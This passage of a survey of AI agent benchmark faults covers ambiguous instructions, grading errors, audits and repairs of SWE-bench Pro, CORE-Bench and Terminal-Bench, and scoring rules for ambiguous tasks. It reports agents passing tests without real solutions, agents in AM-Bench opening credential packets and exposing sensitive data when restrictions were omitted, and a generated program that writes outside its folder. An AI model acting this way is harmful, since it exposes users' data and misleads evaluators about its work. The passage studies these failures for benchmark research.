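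Each benchmark had so few runs that the differences between benchmarks are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval is about 10% to 42% for WebArena, 0% to 14% for WorkArena, and 10.4% to 22.0% for all 150 runs together. The audit provides good evidence that wrong fails are common enough to matter, but not enough evidence to rank the five benchmarks by reliability.

These rates apply to failures, so their effect on a score depends on how often the agent fails. Let s be the recorded score, e the share of failures in which the grader rejected a correct result, and b the share that came from broken tasks. Crediting the correct results and leaving out the broken tasks gives:

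corrected score = (s + (1 − s)e) / (1 − (1 − s)b)

Applying the rates from this audit raises a recorded score of 50% to about 57%. The correction assumes that the agent's failures resemble the audited ones and that all its passing grades are right.

Most of the failing grades were deserved. Dong and colleagues attributed 122 of the 150 failures to the agent. In 36 of those, the agent's main mistake was repeating an action that had no effect. One agent clicked the same button 27 times while the screen stayed the same. In another 18 failures, the agent broke a requirement of the task.

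### How much of the error comes from ambiguity

Only some of these faults involve a defensible reading of the instruction. Others, such as a machine without a battery or a search engine that has shut down, don't involve ambiguity. Audits that sort faults by type give a better idea of how often the instruction itself is the problem.

In the broadest audit, Auto Benchmark Audit, Wang and colleagues had an auditing agent read 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, usually sampling a few hundred tasks from each of the larger ones. They chose benchmarks that at least two of five AI companies had cited in recent model releases, and added others from papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference. The agent reported at least one major fault in 25.7% of the tasks and only minor faults in another 15.1%. Human reviewers fully confirmed only 73% of the major findings they checked, so the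 true share of tasks with a major fault may be closer to a fifth than a quarter, unless the agent missed many such tasks.

The auditor assigns each fault to the instruction, the agent's environment or the evaluation. Instruction faults, which include ambiguity and missing information, account for 65% of the faults in mathematics benchmarks and 69% in science benchmarks, where the grader usually compares the answer with a single stored value. Evaluation faults are the most common in AI safety benchmarks (51%) and information retrieval benchmarks (57%), where graders are more complicated. These categories don't completely separate ambiguity from other faults, because an evaluation fault can also penalise a defensible reading, for example when a test accepts only one of several valid approaches.

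Rates of major faults differ widely even among benchmarks for agents that use software tools. The auditor found no major faults in the 114 telephone-support tasks of τ²-Bench but reported them in 44 of Toolathlon's 108 long, varied tasks. The 25.7% average is therefore a poor guide to the rate in any particular benchmark.

Wang and colleagues also compared audits of eight benchmarks with and without records of agents' attempts. When the auditor had just the task and its grader, it found on average only 53% of the major faults that it found with the records. Some problems, such as a website that has changed, become visible only when an agent runs into them.

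Removing the flagged tasks raised average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and by 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. This is weaker evidence of unfair grading than it may seem, because removing any tasks that agents often fail will raise the average, whether or not the tasks are faulty.

Tu and colleagues found that underspecified instructions were the most frequent problem in 50 bioinformatics tasks from the BIXBench benchmark. One task is to calculate how strongly gene length correlates with average activity across all protein-coding genes. The reference solution first removes some genes according to their activity, a step that isn't in the question. In another task, the reference solution leaves out two samples, which isn't in the question either. A scientist who follows either question as written may get a different number from the reference answer. All five auditing models caught the missing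 samples, which the experts who had already revised the benchmark had overlooked.

### CORE-Bench: from 78% to 95% by regrading

CORE-Bench measures whether an agent can reproduce published research. In its hardest version, the agent receives a paper's code and data but no instructions for running them. It has to get the code to work and then answer questions about the results. Kapoor, one of the benchmark's creators, describes a review of its grading in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (2025). After the researcher Nicholas Carlini reported grading errors, Kapoor's team checked Claude Opus 4.5's answers and accepted them on eight tasks where the grading had been at fault. The team also removed one task because it needed a dataset that was no longer online. The agent's score rose from 78% to 95%.

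Some of the affected tasks were underspecified, and the grader had failed a valid interpretation. In others, the grader was too strict about numbers. The benchmark's creators had run each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval:

mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

Here s is the standard deviation of the results and n is the number of runs. For three runs, t is 4.30, so the interval extends about five standard deviations on either side of the mean. But when all three runs gave the same result, s was zero and the interval shrank to a single number, so an agent failed if its answer differed by even a tiny rounding error.

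The creators had missed these problems when they built the benchmark because the best agents at the time scored only about 20%. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of the most common causes of failure then was a conflict between software versions that the agent could not resolve. Agents that stopped there never got far enough for the wording of a question to matter.

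The public leaderboard *CORE-Bench Hard* now shows two scores for Claude Opus 4.5, 77.78% from the automatic grader and 95.5% after manual checking. Every other entry has only an automatic score, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 62.22% using the same Claude Code software. The gap between 95.5% and 62.22% is partly due to the manual checking, which only the Opus 4.5 score includes.

In a later and fuller audit, Nadgir and colleagues found errors in 15 of the 45 tasks. Seven had grading errors, four were unsolvable, three had unclear or mistaken questions, and one had a wrong reference answer. One unclear question asked for the best accuracy on "a test dataset" without specifying which one. Some of the grading errors also involved ambiguity. In one, the question asked for the colour of the line with the highest activation, but the results included two plots of that quantity in different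 colours. Ambiguity therefore played a part in at least a few of the 15 tasks and at most ten.

### Audits that could not find wrong passes

An audit that examines only failures can raise a score but never lower it. Dong and colleagues sampled only failing runs and say they cannot estimate how many passing grades were wrong. OpenAI's February audit had a similar limitation because it examined tasks that o3 did not solve consistently, which would seldom include tasks whose tests were too easy to pass. The first regrading of CORE-Bench also concentrated on answers that the grader had rejected.

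Auto Benchmark Audit and the July audit of SWE-bench Pro could both detect tests that check too little, because their auditors read the tests. Reading the tests shows where a wrong solution could pass, but to count how many did, someone has to check the solutions that passed.

Nadgir and colleagues examined passing runs on CORE-Bench as well as failing ones. They found 20 tasks in which an agent could get the right answer without reproducing the research. One task was to give the label of the blue line in a plot, which an agent could guess from the plotting software's default colour order. In another, the agent could count rows in a file that came with the paper. Four of these 20 were also among the 15 tasks with errors, so 31 of the 45 tasks had at least one of these problems.

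The team removed 16 tasks, corrected 15 and added 10. On the resulting 39-task benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 with Claude Code scored 89.7%, below the 95.5% it had received when the team regraded only its failures. With so few tasks, and 10 of them new, the difference could be due to chance. The best agent, which used the newer Claude Opus 4.6, solved all 39.

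## Repairing the task: rewrite the instruction, loosen the test or drop it

When auditors find a faulty task, the benchmark's maintainers can rewrite the instruction, loosen the test or drop the task.

Each of these three repairs would stop django-16667 from wrongly failing agents, but would also change what the benchmark measures. If the instruction says to return "0-0-0", the agent no longer has to work out what to return. A looser test leaves that choice to the agent but might accept a bad one. If the task is dropped, the benchmark no longer tests whether agents can fix the crash.

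Maintainers disagree about which repair is best. In 2026, the team repairing SWE-bench Pro rewrote instructions and left the tests unchanged, while the maintainers of Terminal-Bench preferred to loosen tests.

### Rewriting the instruction

Three months after OpenAI published its July 2026 audit of SWE-bench Pro, Scale AI and Reflection AI released a repaired version of the benchmark. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) describe reviewing all 731 public tasks. They repaired 391, discarded 89, and left 251 unchanged except for improvements to the shared grading software, which left 642 tasks in the new version.

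If the reference solution adds a behaviour that a hidden test checks, the engineers required the instruction to state that behaviour, but not how the reference solution produces it. They did not edit tests to match instructions or rewrite instructions to match wrong tests. In one task, the instruction says that a function receives a single element of a web page, but the hidden test passes it a whole document. The engineers discarded that task because the mistake was in the test.

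They followed the same rule in deleting text from instructions that gave too much away. One instruction originally specified the function and the block of code within it that the agent should edit. The revised instruction specifies only which error the application should raise when decryption fails.

A task from vuls, a program that scans computers for vulnerable software, shows what a rewrite can change. The agent has to make vuls find installed Mac applications. A Mac application is a folder whose name ends in ".app", containing a file that records the application's name. The hidden test supplies a folder called Sample.app in which the name can't be read, and it passes only if the scanner reports the name as "Sample" and leaves the version empty.

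The original instruction required agents to preserve names exactly as returned, trimming only whitespace. Some agents therefore reported "Sample.app", and others reported the error text that came back in place of the name. Every run before the repair failed. The new instruction requires agents to use the folder's name without ".app" and to leave unreadable fields empty. All five systems that then attempted the task passed. The new wording follows the rule because it doesn't explain how the reference solution extracts the name, but it does specify every choice that previously made agents fail.

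A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, checked each rewritten instruction by writing a solution from it. The repair went into the benchmark only if this solution passed the hidden tests. A person suits this job better than a model, which might remember the original fix and pass despite a gap in the text. But one engineer is a small sample. If 30% of competent developers would still read the new instruction in a way that fails, one engineer will miss the problem 70% of the time, and two working independently will both miss it 49% of the time. This check also can't detect an instruction that gives too much away, because extra hints only make the tests easier to pass.

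Twenty-three engineers spent a total of 404 hours on the review, or about two hours for each of the 200 tasks that the final round of automatic audits had flagged.

Zheng and colleagues separately repaired the same benchmark as SWE-Bench Pro Verified. According to Aggarwal and Hu, they started with 119 tasks publicly reported as faulty and revised 102, including 75 with tests that were too narrow. Zheng's team checked the revisions with trial runs by models. Trial runs cost less than a blind human attempt but are more vulnerable to memorized solutions. A review that starts from public reports will also miss faults nobody has reported.

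### What else raised the scores

Dan and colleagues followed up on 27 of the tasks with rewritten instructions. Every configuration they had tried on the old version had failed the same 18 of these tasks, and all the frontier systems now solve 15. On the full benchmark, the best system, Claude Opus 5 running in Claude Code, solves 99.4% and fails only four tasks. Clearer instructions explain only part of that score, because most of the repairs had nothing to do with wording.

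| Main fault | Usual effect on grades | Tasks repaired | Tasks discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty grading software or environment | Correct solutions fail | 228 | 19 |
| Tests require something unstated | Correct solutions fail | 119 | 22 |
| Instruction contradicts the tests | Correct solutions fail | 10 | 5 |
| Instruction gives away the solution | The task is too easy | 18 | 4 |
| Tests check too little | Incomplete solutions pass | 1 | 33 |
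| Other | Varies | 15 | 6 |

In one task with faulty grading software, any correct solution has to update a sample configuration file. The hidden tests included their own edit to that file, and the old grader could not apply it over the agent's version, so it failed the agent without running the tests. This conflict between edits caused 44 failed runs by the models Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 on the old benchmark and none on the new one. On 253 tasks, the old grader also ran every test in the project instead of just the relevant ones, and sometimes ran out of memory or time.

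Of the 89 discarded tasks, 46 had faults that could make correct solutions fail, so removing them should raise scores. Another 37 were too easy to pass, so removing them may lower scores slightly.

The agents may also have passed some tasks by recalling the original fixes, which were public before developers trained these models. The 99.4% therefore shows that strong agents can pass nearly all the repaired tasks, but not how much of the improvement came from removing ambiguity.

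The best system fails only four tasks, so the benchmark can't rank the leading models. Dan and colleagues argue that it is still useful for comparing costs and cheaper models, which score as low as 87.2%. They also selected 51 harder tasks, on which scores range from 52.9% to 98.0%.

### Loosening the test

The maintainers of Terminal-Bench repaired 28 of its 89 tasks in version 2.1. The company Z.ai had already repaired eleven of them by rewriting each instruction to state what the test checks. The Terminal-Bench maintainers adopted Z.ai's repair for four of the eleven and more often changed the test instead. According to *Benchmarks as Software*, they preferred changing the test because an instruction that states what the grader expects reveals part of the solution, while a looser grader leaves the task as hard as its author intended.

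Dan and colleagues argue the opposite, that weakening a test to fit an instruction changes what the benchmark measures. Both objections are sound, but they apply to different details. Telling an agent to write "Sample" makes the task barely easier, since the choice was mostly arbitrary, but telling it which unusual input will crash its program could give away the hardest part. Loosening a test is harmful when it stops checking a detail that matters to the user, and safe otherwise.

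Loosening a test can raise pass rates a lot. One Terminal-Bench task calls for a single file that works as both a C program and a Python program. The maintainers changed only the test, and the average pass rate rose from 5% to 80%. On a similar task for Rust and C, it rose from 5% to 66.7%. The test for another task, query-optimize, required the agent to leave a database file unchanged. Instead of loosening that test, the maintainers added the requirement to the instruction.

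Version 2.1 as a whole, which also fixed outdated software and tight time limits, raised some agents' scores by up to 12 percentage points. The ranking of 19 agents stayed much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.958, and no agent moved more than three places. The two weakest agents scored lower. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, so making them solvable did little for agents that rarely solve hard tasks.

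Loosening the test also lets maintainers regrade saved work, whereas changing the instruction means the agents have to run again, because their earlier attempts followed a different instruction. Terminal-Bench now builds this distinction into its version numbers. A change to the first number means everyone should rerun their agents, and a change to the second means regrading is enough. Changes to the set of tasks also call for a rerun.

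*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) cautiously loosened some Terminal-Bench tests when running the benchmark under corporate security restrictions. Some tests looked for a tool in one exact location where the restrictions prevented agents from installing it. The researchers repaired tests only by adding acceptable results, and they kept the original grades for comparison. Two of the five repaired tests then passed more solutions under the strictest policy, raising the pass rate from 0% to 80.6% on one task and from 0% to 19.4% on the other.

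The other three didn't change. In one, the agents calculated the right answer, but the repaired test still failed them because a new session couldn't find the software they had installed. A looser test can therefore still catch real failures, at least when someone broadens it by hand and checks the attempts it rejects.

### Regrading 2,186 failed solutions

Aggarwal and Hu measured how many failing grades looser tests would overturn on SWE-bench Verified. They began with the top 30 systems' published solutions to the 117 tasks that both of their model judges had flagged as overspecified. They kept the solutions that failed tests for the reported problem but broke none of the project's existing tests, which left 2,186 solutions to 108 tasks.

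Claude Opus 5.5 then edited the tests. It received the issue, the tests, the reference solution and the judges' objections, but none of the agents' solutions. It could loosen only requirements that the issue left open, and could decline if it disagreed with the judges. Aggarwal and Hu accepted an edit if it met three conditions:

- At least one test for the reported problem still failed on the unfixed code.
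- The reference solution passed.
- Solutions that had passed the original tests still passed.

Claude produced acceptable edits for 93 tasks, changing a median of 11 lines of test code, and declined the other 15. The model calls cost about $7. Of the 2,186 failed solutions, 1,331 (61%) passed the loosened tests, counting solutions to the 15 declined tasks as failures.

The issue in pylint-4661 asks pylint to stop storing data in its own folder in the user's home directory. It cites a standard that puts such data under ".local/share". The original test instead requires the system's cache directory, and none of the top 30 systems passed it. All 30 solutions passed the loosened test, including one that used the exact location named in the issue.

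Loosening a test will let more solutions pass, even if nothing was wrong with the test. To see how much of the 61% came from this effect, Aggarwal and Hu repeated the procedure on 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged. These tasks had 417 failed solutions. In one version, they told Claude that the tests were fine but that it had to loosen one requirement anyway. In another, they gave it no objections and allowed it to leave the tests unchanged.

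| Tasks | What Claude had to do | Failed solutions that then passed |
|---|---|---|
| 108 flagged | Loosen the tests if it agreed with the judges' objections | 61% |
| 108 flagged | Loosen the tests if it saw a need, without the objections | 49% |
| 79 unflagged | Loosen one requirement regardless | 29% |
| 79 unflagged | Loosen the tests if it saw a need, without the objections | 0% |

The forced edits show how easily loosening a test lets wrong solutions pass. Five tasks produced 96 of the 120 solutions that passed after forced loosening. Aggarwal and Hu read a few solutions to each, and in four of the five tasks those solutions fixed the reported case but missed a related one that the deleted requirement had covered. Some of the 61% are probably similar partial fixes. Subtracting 29 from 61 would not give the share that is correct, because the two groups contain different tasks and Claude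 removed different kinds of requirement from each.

The 0% result is weaker support for the flags than it appears, because Claude was also one of the two judges. When it left the unflagged tasks unedited, it was partly repeating its own judgment.

If every solution that passed the loosened tests counted as correct, each of the top 30 systems would gain between 33 and 60 of the 500 tasks, or 7 to 12 percentage points. Twenty-eight of them would change rank, by up to ten places. One simple agent running GPT-5.2 would gain 60 tasks and rise from 23rd to 14th. Forcing looser tests on the unflagged tasks would add only 2 to 6 tasks per system.

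Aggarwal and Hu treat these gains as upper bounds, since a solution can pass a loosened test and still be wrong. The new test for pylint-4661 accepts almost any full path that names pylint, so it would also pass a solution that stored the data in a temporary folder. The three conditions for accepting an edit would not catch this, because they check that good solutions pass and that the unfixed code fails, but not that other bad solutions fail. The bounds also cover only the flagged tasks. They leave out another 87 that only one of the two judges flagged, which may withhold credit too.

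Loosening a test can let more wrong solutions pass, and many tests are already too weak. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,487 passing attempts on five coding benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. Its auditing agents wrote new tests for requirements in the instructions and kept only those that the reference solution passed. By these tests, 34.4% of the passing attempts violated a requirement. Maintainers who loosen one check could use the same method to add missing ones.

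### Dropping the task

Dropping a task is the quickest repair and avoids arguments over new wording. It also works for collections too large to repair by hand. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026), a large, automatically collected set of coding tasks, includes a task only if three language models all judge the issue clear enough to implement. Dan and colleagues discarded 33 tasks because the tests checked too little and their engineers would not be writing new ones.

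However, dropping flagged tasks would remove a larger share of the long tasks than of the short ones. In SWE-bench Verified, the judges that Aggarwal and Hu use flagged 13% of the tasks that reviewers expected to take under 15 minutes, but 58% of those expected to take more than an hour. Dropping every flagged task would cut these longer tasks from 9% of the benchmark to 5%. Faulty tests may partly explain why these tasks look hard for agents, but the reviewers' time estimates don't depend on whether agents pass.

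Dropping ambiguous tasks would also remove ordinary vague requests from a benchmark. *AdaPlanBench* (2026), a test of household planning, leaves out vague requests because they are difficult to grade consistently, though it acknowledges that they may be realistic. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* page lists the removal of ambiguous issues among the faults of earlier benchmarks. SWE-bench Pro kept such issues but added written requirements, which make them gradable but also less ambiguous. A high score on either kind of benchmark doesn't show that an agent can handle a vague request.

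### Should obvious requirements stay unstated?

Jonathan Gabor, in *Maybe benchmarks should be broken?*, argues that careful repair can make a benchmark less useful. He asked GPT-5 mini to write a minimal version of Git, the program that programmers use to save and restore snapshots of a project. The result passed a set of simple tests, but Gabor found four problems when he inspected it. Two broke explicit instructions, so new tests could catch them. Another seemed a defensible design choice. The last was a serious flaw that let the program save and overwrite files outside the project's folder, which the instructions didn't forbid.

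Gabor, who audits benchmarks, says he would mark a test for this problem as too strict because the instructions never mention the requirement. The usual repair would be to add the requirement to the instructions. But if maintainers do this for every constraint and side effect, the agent only has to follow a list, whereas a software developer is expected to think of such things without being told. Gabor therefore encourages benchmark creators to leave out some requirements, especially those obvious to a human developer, and see which ones agents miss.

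Gabor also tried a stronger model, GPT-5.2-Codex. It did better overall, but its program could still reach outside the folder in 75% of runs. This percentage is very uncertain because he ran the model only "a couple times", and both models are now old. The example shows that the failure happens, but it doesn't establish how common it is among current agents.

Other evidence supports his wider point that a solution can pass tests without being useful. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked real project maintainers to review solutions that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, and they would not have accepted many of them. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) grades solutions against detailed criteria for code that a project would accept, and Cognition says that models struggle to respect unstated constraints. The top score is 45.5%, compared with 99.4% on SWE-Bench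 Pro V2. The two benchmarks use different tasks and scoring methods, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of unstated requirements, but it does show that models with near-perfect scores on one benchmark can still have much room for improvement.

Gabor's argument works for professional norms. Most competent developers would agree that a program shouldn't overwrite files outside its own folder, and an agent that misses this has shown poor judgement. But an agent that returns "0-12-1" instead of "0-0-0", or names a helper function differently from the reference solution, hasn't shown poor judgement. Professional judgement can't supply those details, so leaving them unstated tests only luck or memory. His argument therefore gives no reason to leave out most of the requirements that Dan and colleagues added to instructions, which were typically exact values, strings, orderings and function signatures.

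Some norms depend on what the work is for. A reader of Gabor's post replied that a reasonable developer might put off the folder check in a minimal first version, and that agents would probably do much better if told that the program was for a large business. So rather than state the requirement, the instruction could say only who will use the program and for what, and leave the agent to infer that the program needs protection. Maintainers could then give the task to several developers who haven't seen the tests. If nearly all of them add the protection, it is fair to test for it without mentioning it. If they split, the instruction is still ambiguous.

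Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* puts much of Gabor's proposal into practice. Its instructions read like short messages from a colleague, whereas a SWE-bench Pro instruction that it reproduces runs to about 6,000 characters. Its tests can check for important practices that the instruction doesn't mention but that the project's existing code follows. Such tests can be fair because the agent being tested can find these practices by reading the code. For details that the code doesn't settle, an AI agent uses recipes written by experts to adapt the tests to each submitted solution, so a solution doesn't have to match the reference in every name and value.

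## Scoring rules that credit more than one reading

Some benchmark builders want vague requests in their tests because real users make them. They can't repair the vagueness away, so they need a rule for grading an agent that chose one reading when the author had another in mind. There are four main options:

- **Match the author.** The agent passes only if it delivers the reading that the author had in mind.
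- **Accept any defensible reading.** The agent passes if its result satisfies any defensible reading. A loosened test does this for the detail it stops checking.
- **Weight by probability.** The score is the probability that someone making this request would mean the reading that the agent delivered.
- **Allow several attempts.** The agent may submit a fixed number of results, and it passes if one of them is what the author meant.

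### One task under four rules

Suppose a request has three readings, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The author meant the first, and the agent carries out the second without mistakes.

| Rule | Score | What it encourages | What the builders must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the author | 0 | Choosing the likeliest reading | One reference solution |
| Accept any defensible reading | 1 | Choosing the easiest reading | Every defensible reading, or a judge who can recognise one |
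| Weight by probability | 0.3 | Choosing the likeliest reading | Every reading and its probability |
| Allow two attempts | 1 if the other attempt is the first reading | Covering the likeliest readings | One reference solution and a limit on attempts |

Over many such requests, an agent that attempted the two most likely readings would cover the author's reading 90% of the time, since 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9.

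Matching and weighting reward the same choice. An agent that always delivers the most likely reading averages 0.6 under both rules, and one that always delivers the second averages 0.3. But matching gives 0 or 1 on each task, depending on what that author happened to mean, and weighting removes this luck. A weighted score looks low beside the scores on clean tasks, because even a perfect agent can't get more than 0.6 here. Builders can fix that by dividing it by the highest probability, which gives 1 for the first reading and 0.5 for the second.

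Accepting any defensible reading does not reward the agent for choosing the one the user probably wants. Suppose the agent can carry out the first reading correctly half the time and the third 95% of the time. If it has to match the author's reading, the first scores higher on average, at 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 against 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095. If any defensible reading counts, the third scores higher, at 0.95 against 0.5. The rule works best where users would be equally happy with every accepted result, as they probably would be with several of the possible return values in django-16667.

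Allowing several attempts tests whether the agent knows the range of readings, but not whether it can choose among them. It also lets the agent pass despite ordinary mistakes. An agent that gets an unambiguous task right 70% of the time would pass 91% of the time with two independent attempts.

The probabilities are the hardest part to supply. Builders could have ten developers attempt the task and count their choices, but if six choose the first reading, the 95% confidence interval for its true share runs from about 31% to 83%. A reading that one developer in ten would choose has a 35% chance of not appearing among the ten. The count also measures what people do with a request, which may differ from what the requester wants. For django-16667, counting the fifteen submissions that Gerek and colleagues examined would give the widened handler a weight of 0.87, although Django's maintainers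 chose something else.

### Questions with several correct answers

Question-answering researchers faced this problem before agents were common. For *AmbigQA*, Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) paid workers to search Wikipedia for every plausible answer to 14,042 questions that people had typed into Google. More than half of the questions in the development and test sets had more than one. For example, a question about when the first Harry Potter film came out could refer to its London premiere on 4 November 2001 or its general release on 16 November.

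A system has to return a list of answers, each with a rewritten question that only that answer fits. The basic score combines precision, the share of the system's answers that are correct, with recall, the share of the accepted answers that it found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A system that gives only 16 November has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so its F1 is 0.67. A system that gives both dates along with two wrong ones also gets 0.67. F1 is stricter than accepting any defensible reading, because a system gets full credit only if it gives all of them and no wrong ones.

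Finding all of them is difficult for people too. For each development and test question, two workers searched separately and a third checked their answers. Scoring the two workers' lists against each other on the development set gave an F1 of only 60.8 out of 100. Workers and researchers agreed much better on a sample of 50 checked questions, with an F1 of 89.0. Each training question had only one worker, and 47% of the training questions have several recorded answers, compared with 51% in the development set and 56% in the test set. Min and colleagues suspect that workers searching alone missed some answers.

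A large number of readings can also be a problem. *ASQA* (2022) builds on the same ambiguous questions but requires a single paragraph that covers every reading. Some questions had as many as 46 readings, so *ASQA* excluded the 417 questions with more than six because a coherent paragraph could hardly cover them all.

### Database questions with several accepted queries

Text-to-SQL is closer to the work that agents do. A model translates a question into a query in SQL, the standard database language, and the grader usually runs the query and compares the result with that of a reference query. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (2026) lists 44 cases with ambiguous questions. "Fresno schools" could mean schools in the city or county of Fresno, and "single-bonded molecules" could mean molecules with at least one single bond or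 only single bonds. *SpotIt* (2025) has a hospital example in which one query counts examinations and another counts distinct patients. Either could be right, depending on whether the person asking cares about the hospital's workload or the number of people it treated.

Some test sets now come with several accepted queries for a single question. *AMBROSIA*, one of two sets that *Probing Ambiguity* (2026) uses, pairs each question with its accepted interpretations and a database for running the queries. The version in that study has 131 ambiguous test questions and 309 clear ones. The clear ones are useful because a model that treats every question as ambiguous shouldn't get full marks. The other set, *AmbiQT*, creates ambiguity by adding duplicate columns and tables under similar names to the database, so that one question has several valid queries.

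*ARCS* (2026) shows how much work it takes to write the accepted queries. GPT-4.1 drafts 180 questions for each database, and human annotators keep the ones that are realistic and ambiguous. They then write a query for every combination of interpretations. A question with three ambiguous points, each with two meanings, would need eight queries. When the possible values are endless, as with the cut-off for a "quick" pit stop, the annotators put a variable in the query.

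A judge can replace the list of queries, though its verdict may depend on how the builders frame the comparison. *Schema-Free Text-to-SQL* (2026) had language models compare a system's queries with human-written ones, with the source hidden. On open-ended questions about company databases, the system's queries averaged 9.00 out of 10 and the human-written ones 8.85, but the human-written query won 61% of direct comparisons. Scores out of ten can evidently hide differences that show up side by side. The model judges agreed with people on 83% of the questions where people had a clear preference.

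### Two attempts at a puzzle

ARC-AGI is a series of visual puzzles. The solver studies a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. According to the technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the answer should follow entirely from the examples, but solvers still get two attempts. ARC Prize (2025), the organisation that runs the benchmark, explains that some puzzles are deliberately ambiguous and that a second attempt also guards against accidental ambiguity and mistakes. It applied the same limit when it tested ARC-AGI-2, the second edition, on people, and at least two of them solved each puzzle.

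The builders don't have to list any readings, because the grader only compares each attempt with the author's grid. But the score then measures whether the right answer is somewhere among the candidates, while most users need an agent to rank it first. *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026) distinguishes between these two abilities. A wrong grid also does no damage, whereas an agent can't take back an email to the wrong customer and try again.

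### Exam questions with two defensible answers

The National Testing Agency's *Information Bulletin* (2025) sets out in advance how JEE (Main), India's engineering entrance exam, will score questions that turn out to have more than one correct answer. A correct answer normally earns four marks and a wrong one loses a mark. If several options prove correct, anyone who chose one of them gets four marks. If all the options are correct, everyone who attempted the question gets four marks. If the agency drops the question, everyone who sat that session gets them. In the January 2026 exam, the agency dropped nine questions and accepted more than one answer to each of four others, according to India TV's *JEE Main final answer key 2026* (2026).

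Candidates do much of the work of finding alternative answers, because they can challenge a provisional answer key before it becomes final. The Wire reports more than 10,000 objections to the keys for a medical entrance re-test in 2026. Benchmark maintainers could invite challenges in the same way, since developers whose agents fail a task have a strong incentive to defend the agents' answers. The maintainers would then need someone impartial to judge the challenges.

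A dispute over India's 2024 medical entrance exam shows why. One question asked whether two statements about atoms were correct. The agency's key marked the second, that atoms of each element are stable and emit their characteristic spectrum, as incorrect. Candidates objected that an older edition of a standard school textbook supported the statement, and the agency accepted both answers. Other candidates went to the Supreme Court, which had three physicists examine the question. In *Vanshika Yadav Versus Union of India & Ors*, Chandrachud (2024), then Chief Justice, accepted their finding that only the original answer was correct and ordered the agency to re-mark the exam. More than 400,000 candidates lost five marks, four for the answer and one as a penalty, according to Careers360's *NEET-UG 2024* (2024).

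Both groups of candidates understood the question the same way but disagreed about a fact, so there was no second reading to credit. Those who used the old textbook could argue that any sensible student would have trusted it. But admission depended on rank, so giving them extra marks lowered other candidates' ranks. An agent that relies on outdated documentation raises a similar problem for a benchmark, and the maintainers have to check whether the agent misread the task or had bad information.

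English exam boards decide case by case how to mark a question after an error. Ofqual's *PQ 59498* (2025), a letter from England's exam regulator to a member of parliament, explains that a board may analyse how students answered, give everyone full marks or discount the question. Boards reported 65 errors in the content of their summer 2024 papers.

Canada's Royal College of Physicians and Surgeons has a rule against hedging. Its examiners give marks for correct answers that aren't in the model answer, but if a question asks for three answers and a candidate writes five, they mark only the first three. A benchmark that accepts several readings could likewise grade only the agent's first result.

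### AM-Bench: grading against restrictions the agent never saw

*AM-Bench*, published in October 2026, keeps the match-the-author rule and measures what happens when information is missing. It adapts 48 tasks, 28 from Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 20 from Harness-Bench. Each task has a full version and six others, in which one kind of information is either ambiguous or missing: the goal, the context (such as which source to use) or the constraints (such as which data the agent may not open).

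They tested five models in each of four harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its input. Each of the 20 combinations attempted every version three times, for a total of 48 × 7 × 20 × 3 = 20,160 runs. Each run had a five-minute limit, and nobody answered the agents' questions.

The grader scores completion and compliance separately. An agent completes a task by producing the required result and taking the required steps. It complies if the log shows no forbidden action. A run succeeds only if the agent does both. The grader applies the full version's goal and restrictions to all seven versions of a task, even where the agent never saw them.

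| Version | Completed | Complied | Succeeded | Asked for clarification | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% | 29.1% |
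| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% | 36.8% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% | 3.2% |

When the instructions lacked a clear goal, most agents left the task unfinished. Agents finished 77.5% of runs when the instructions omitted the restrictions, slightly more than with full instructions. But every finished run broke a restriction, and only a few runs complied overall.

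There is a good case for counting those runs as failures. If an agent exposes a user's credentials, the damage is the same whether or not the user remembered to forbid it. Users do forget, and a company deciding whether to deploy an agent needs to know how it behaves when they do. The results also suggest that the agents' restraint came mostly from their instructions. The model GLM-5.3, running in the Codex harness, exposed sensitive data in 0.7% of runs with full instructions and 95.0% of runs with the restrictions missing.

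The argument against is that some of these agents acted in line with their instructions. In one task, the agent has to find three times for a customer meeting and draft an invitation. The full version includes a ban on opening protected profiles or validation packets, and a warning in the packet tool's description that the tool exposes credentials and isn't needed. The version with missing constraints leaves out both. It includes an instruction to use "any readiness or validation material that appears useful", and the tool is described as a way to get the complete validation packet for the task. An agent that opens the packet has read these instructions sensibly, but the grader still records a violation.

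The 0.0% is therefore a reasonable measure of how often the agents' work met the users' full wishes, but a poor measure of their judgement. None of the 20 combinations succeeded even once, so the figure doesn't distinguish a careful agent from a careless one. If every violation followed from a defensible reading, the success rate under the more lenient rule would be 77.5%. The right figure for judgement lies somewhere between 0.0% and 77.5%. The researchers could narrow that range by scoring agents only on restrictions that nearly all engineers would respect without being told, as with the folder check in Gabor's Git example.

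The last column of the table estimates what the agents' questions could have gained. Whenever an agent asked for clarification, the researchers replaced its result with the average for the same model and harness on the full version of the task:

estimated success = average of (1 − C) × J + C × F

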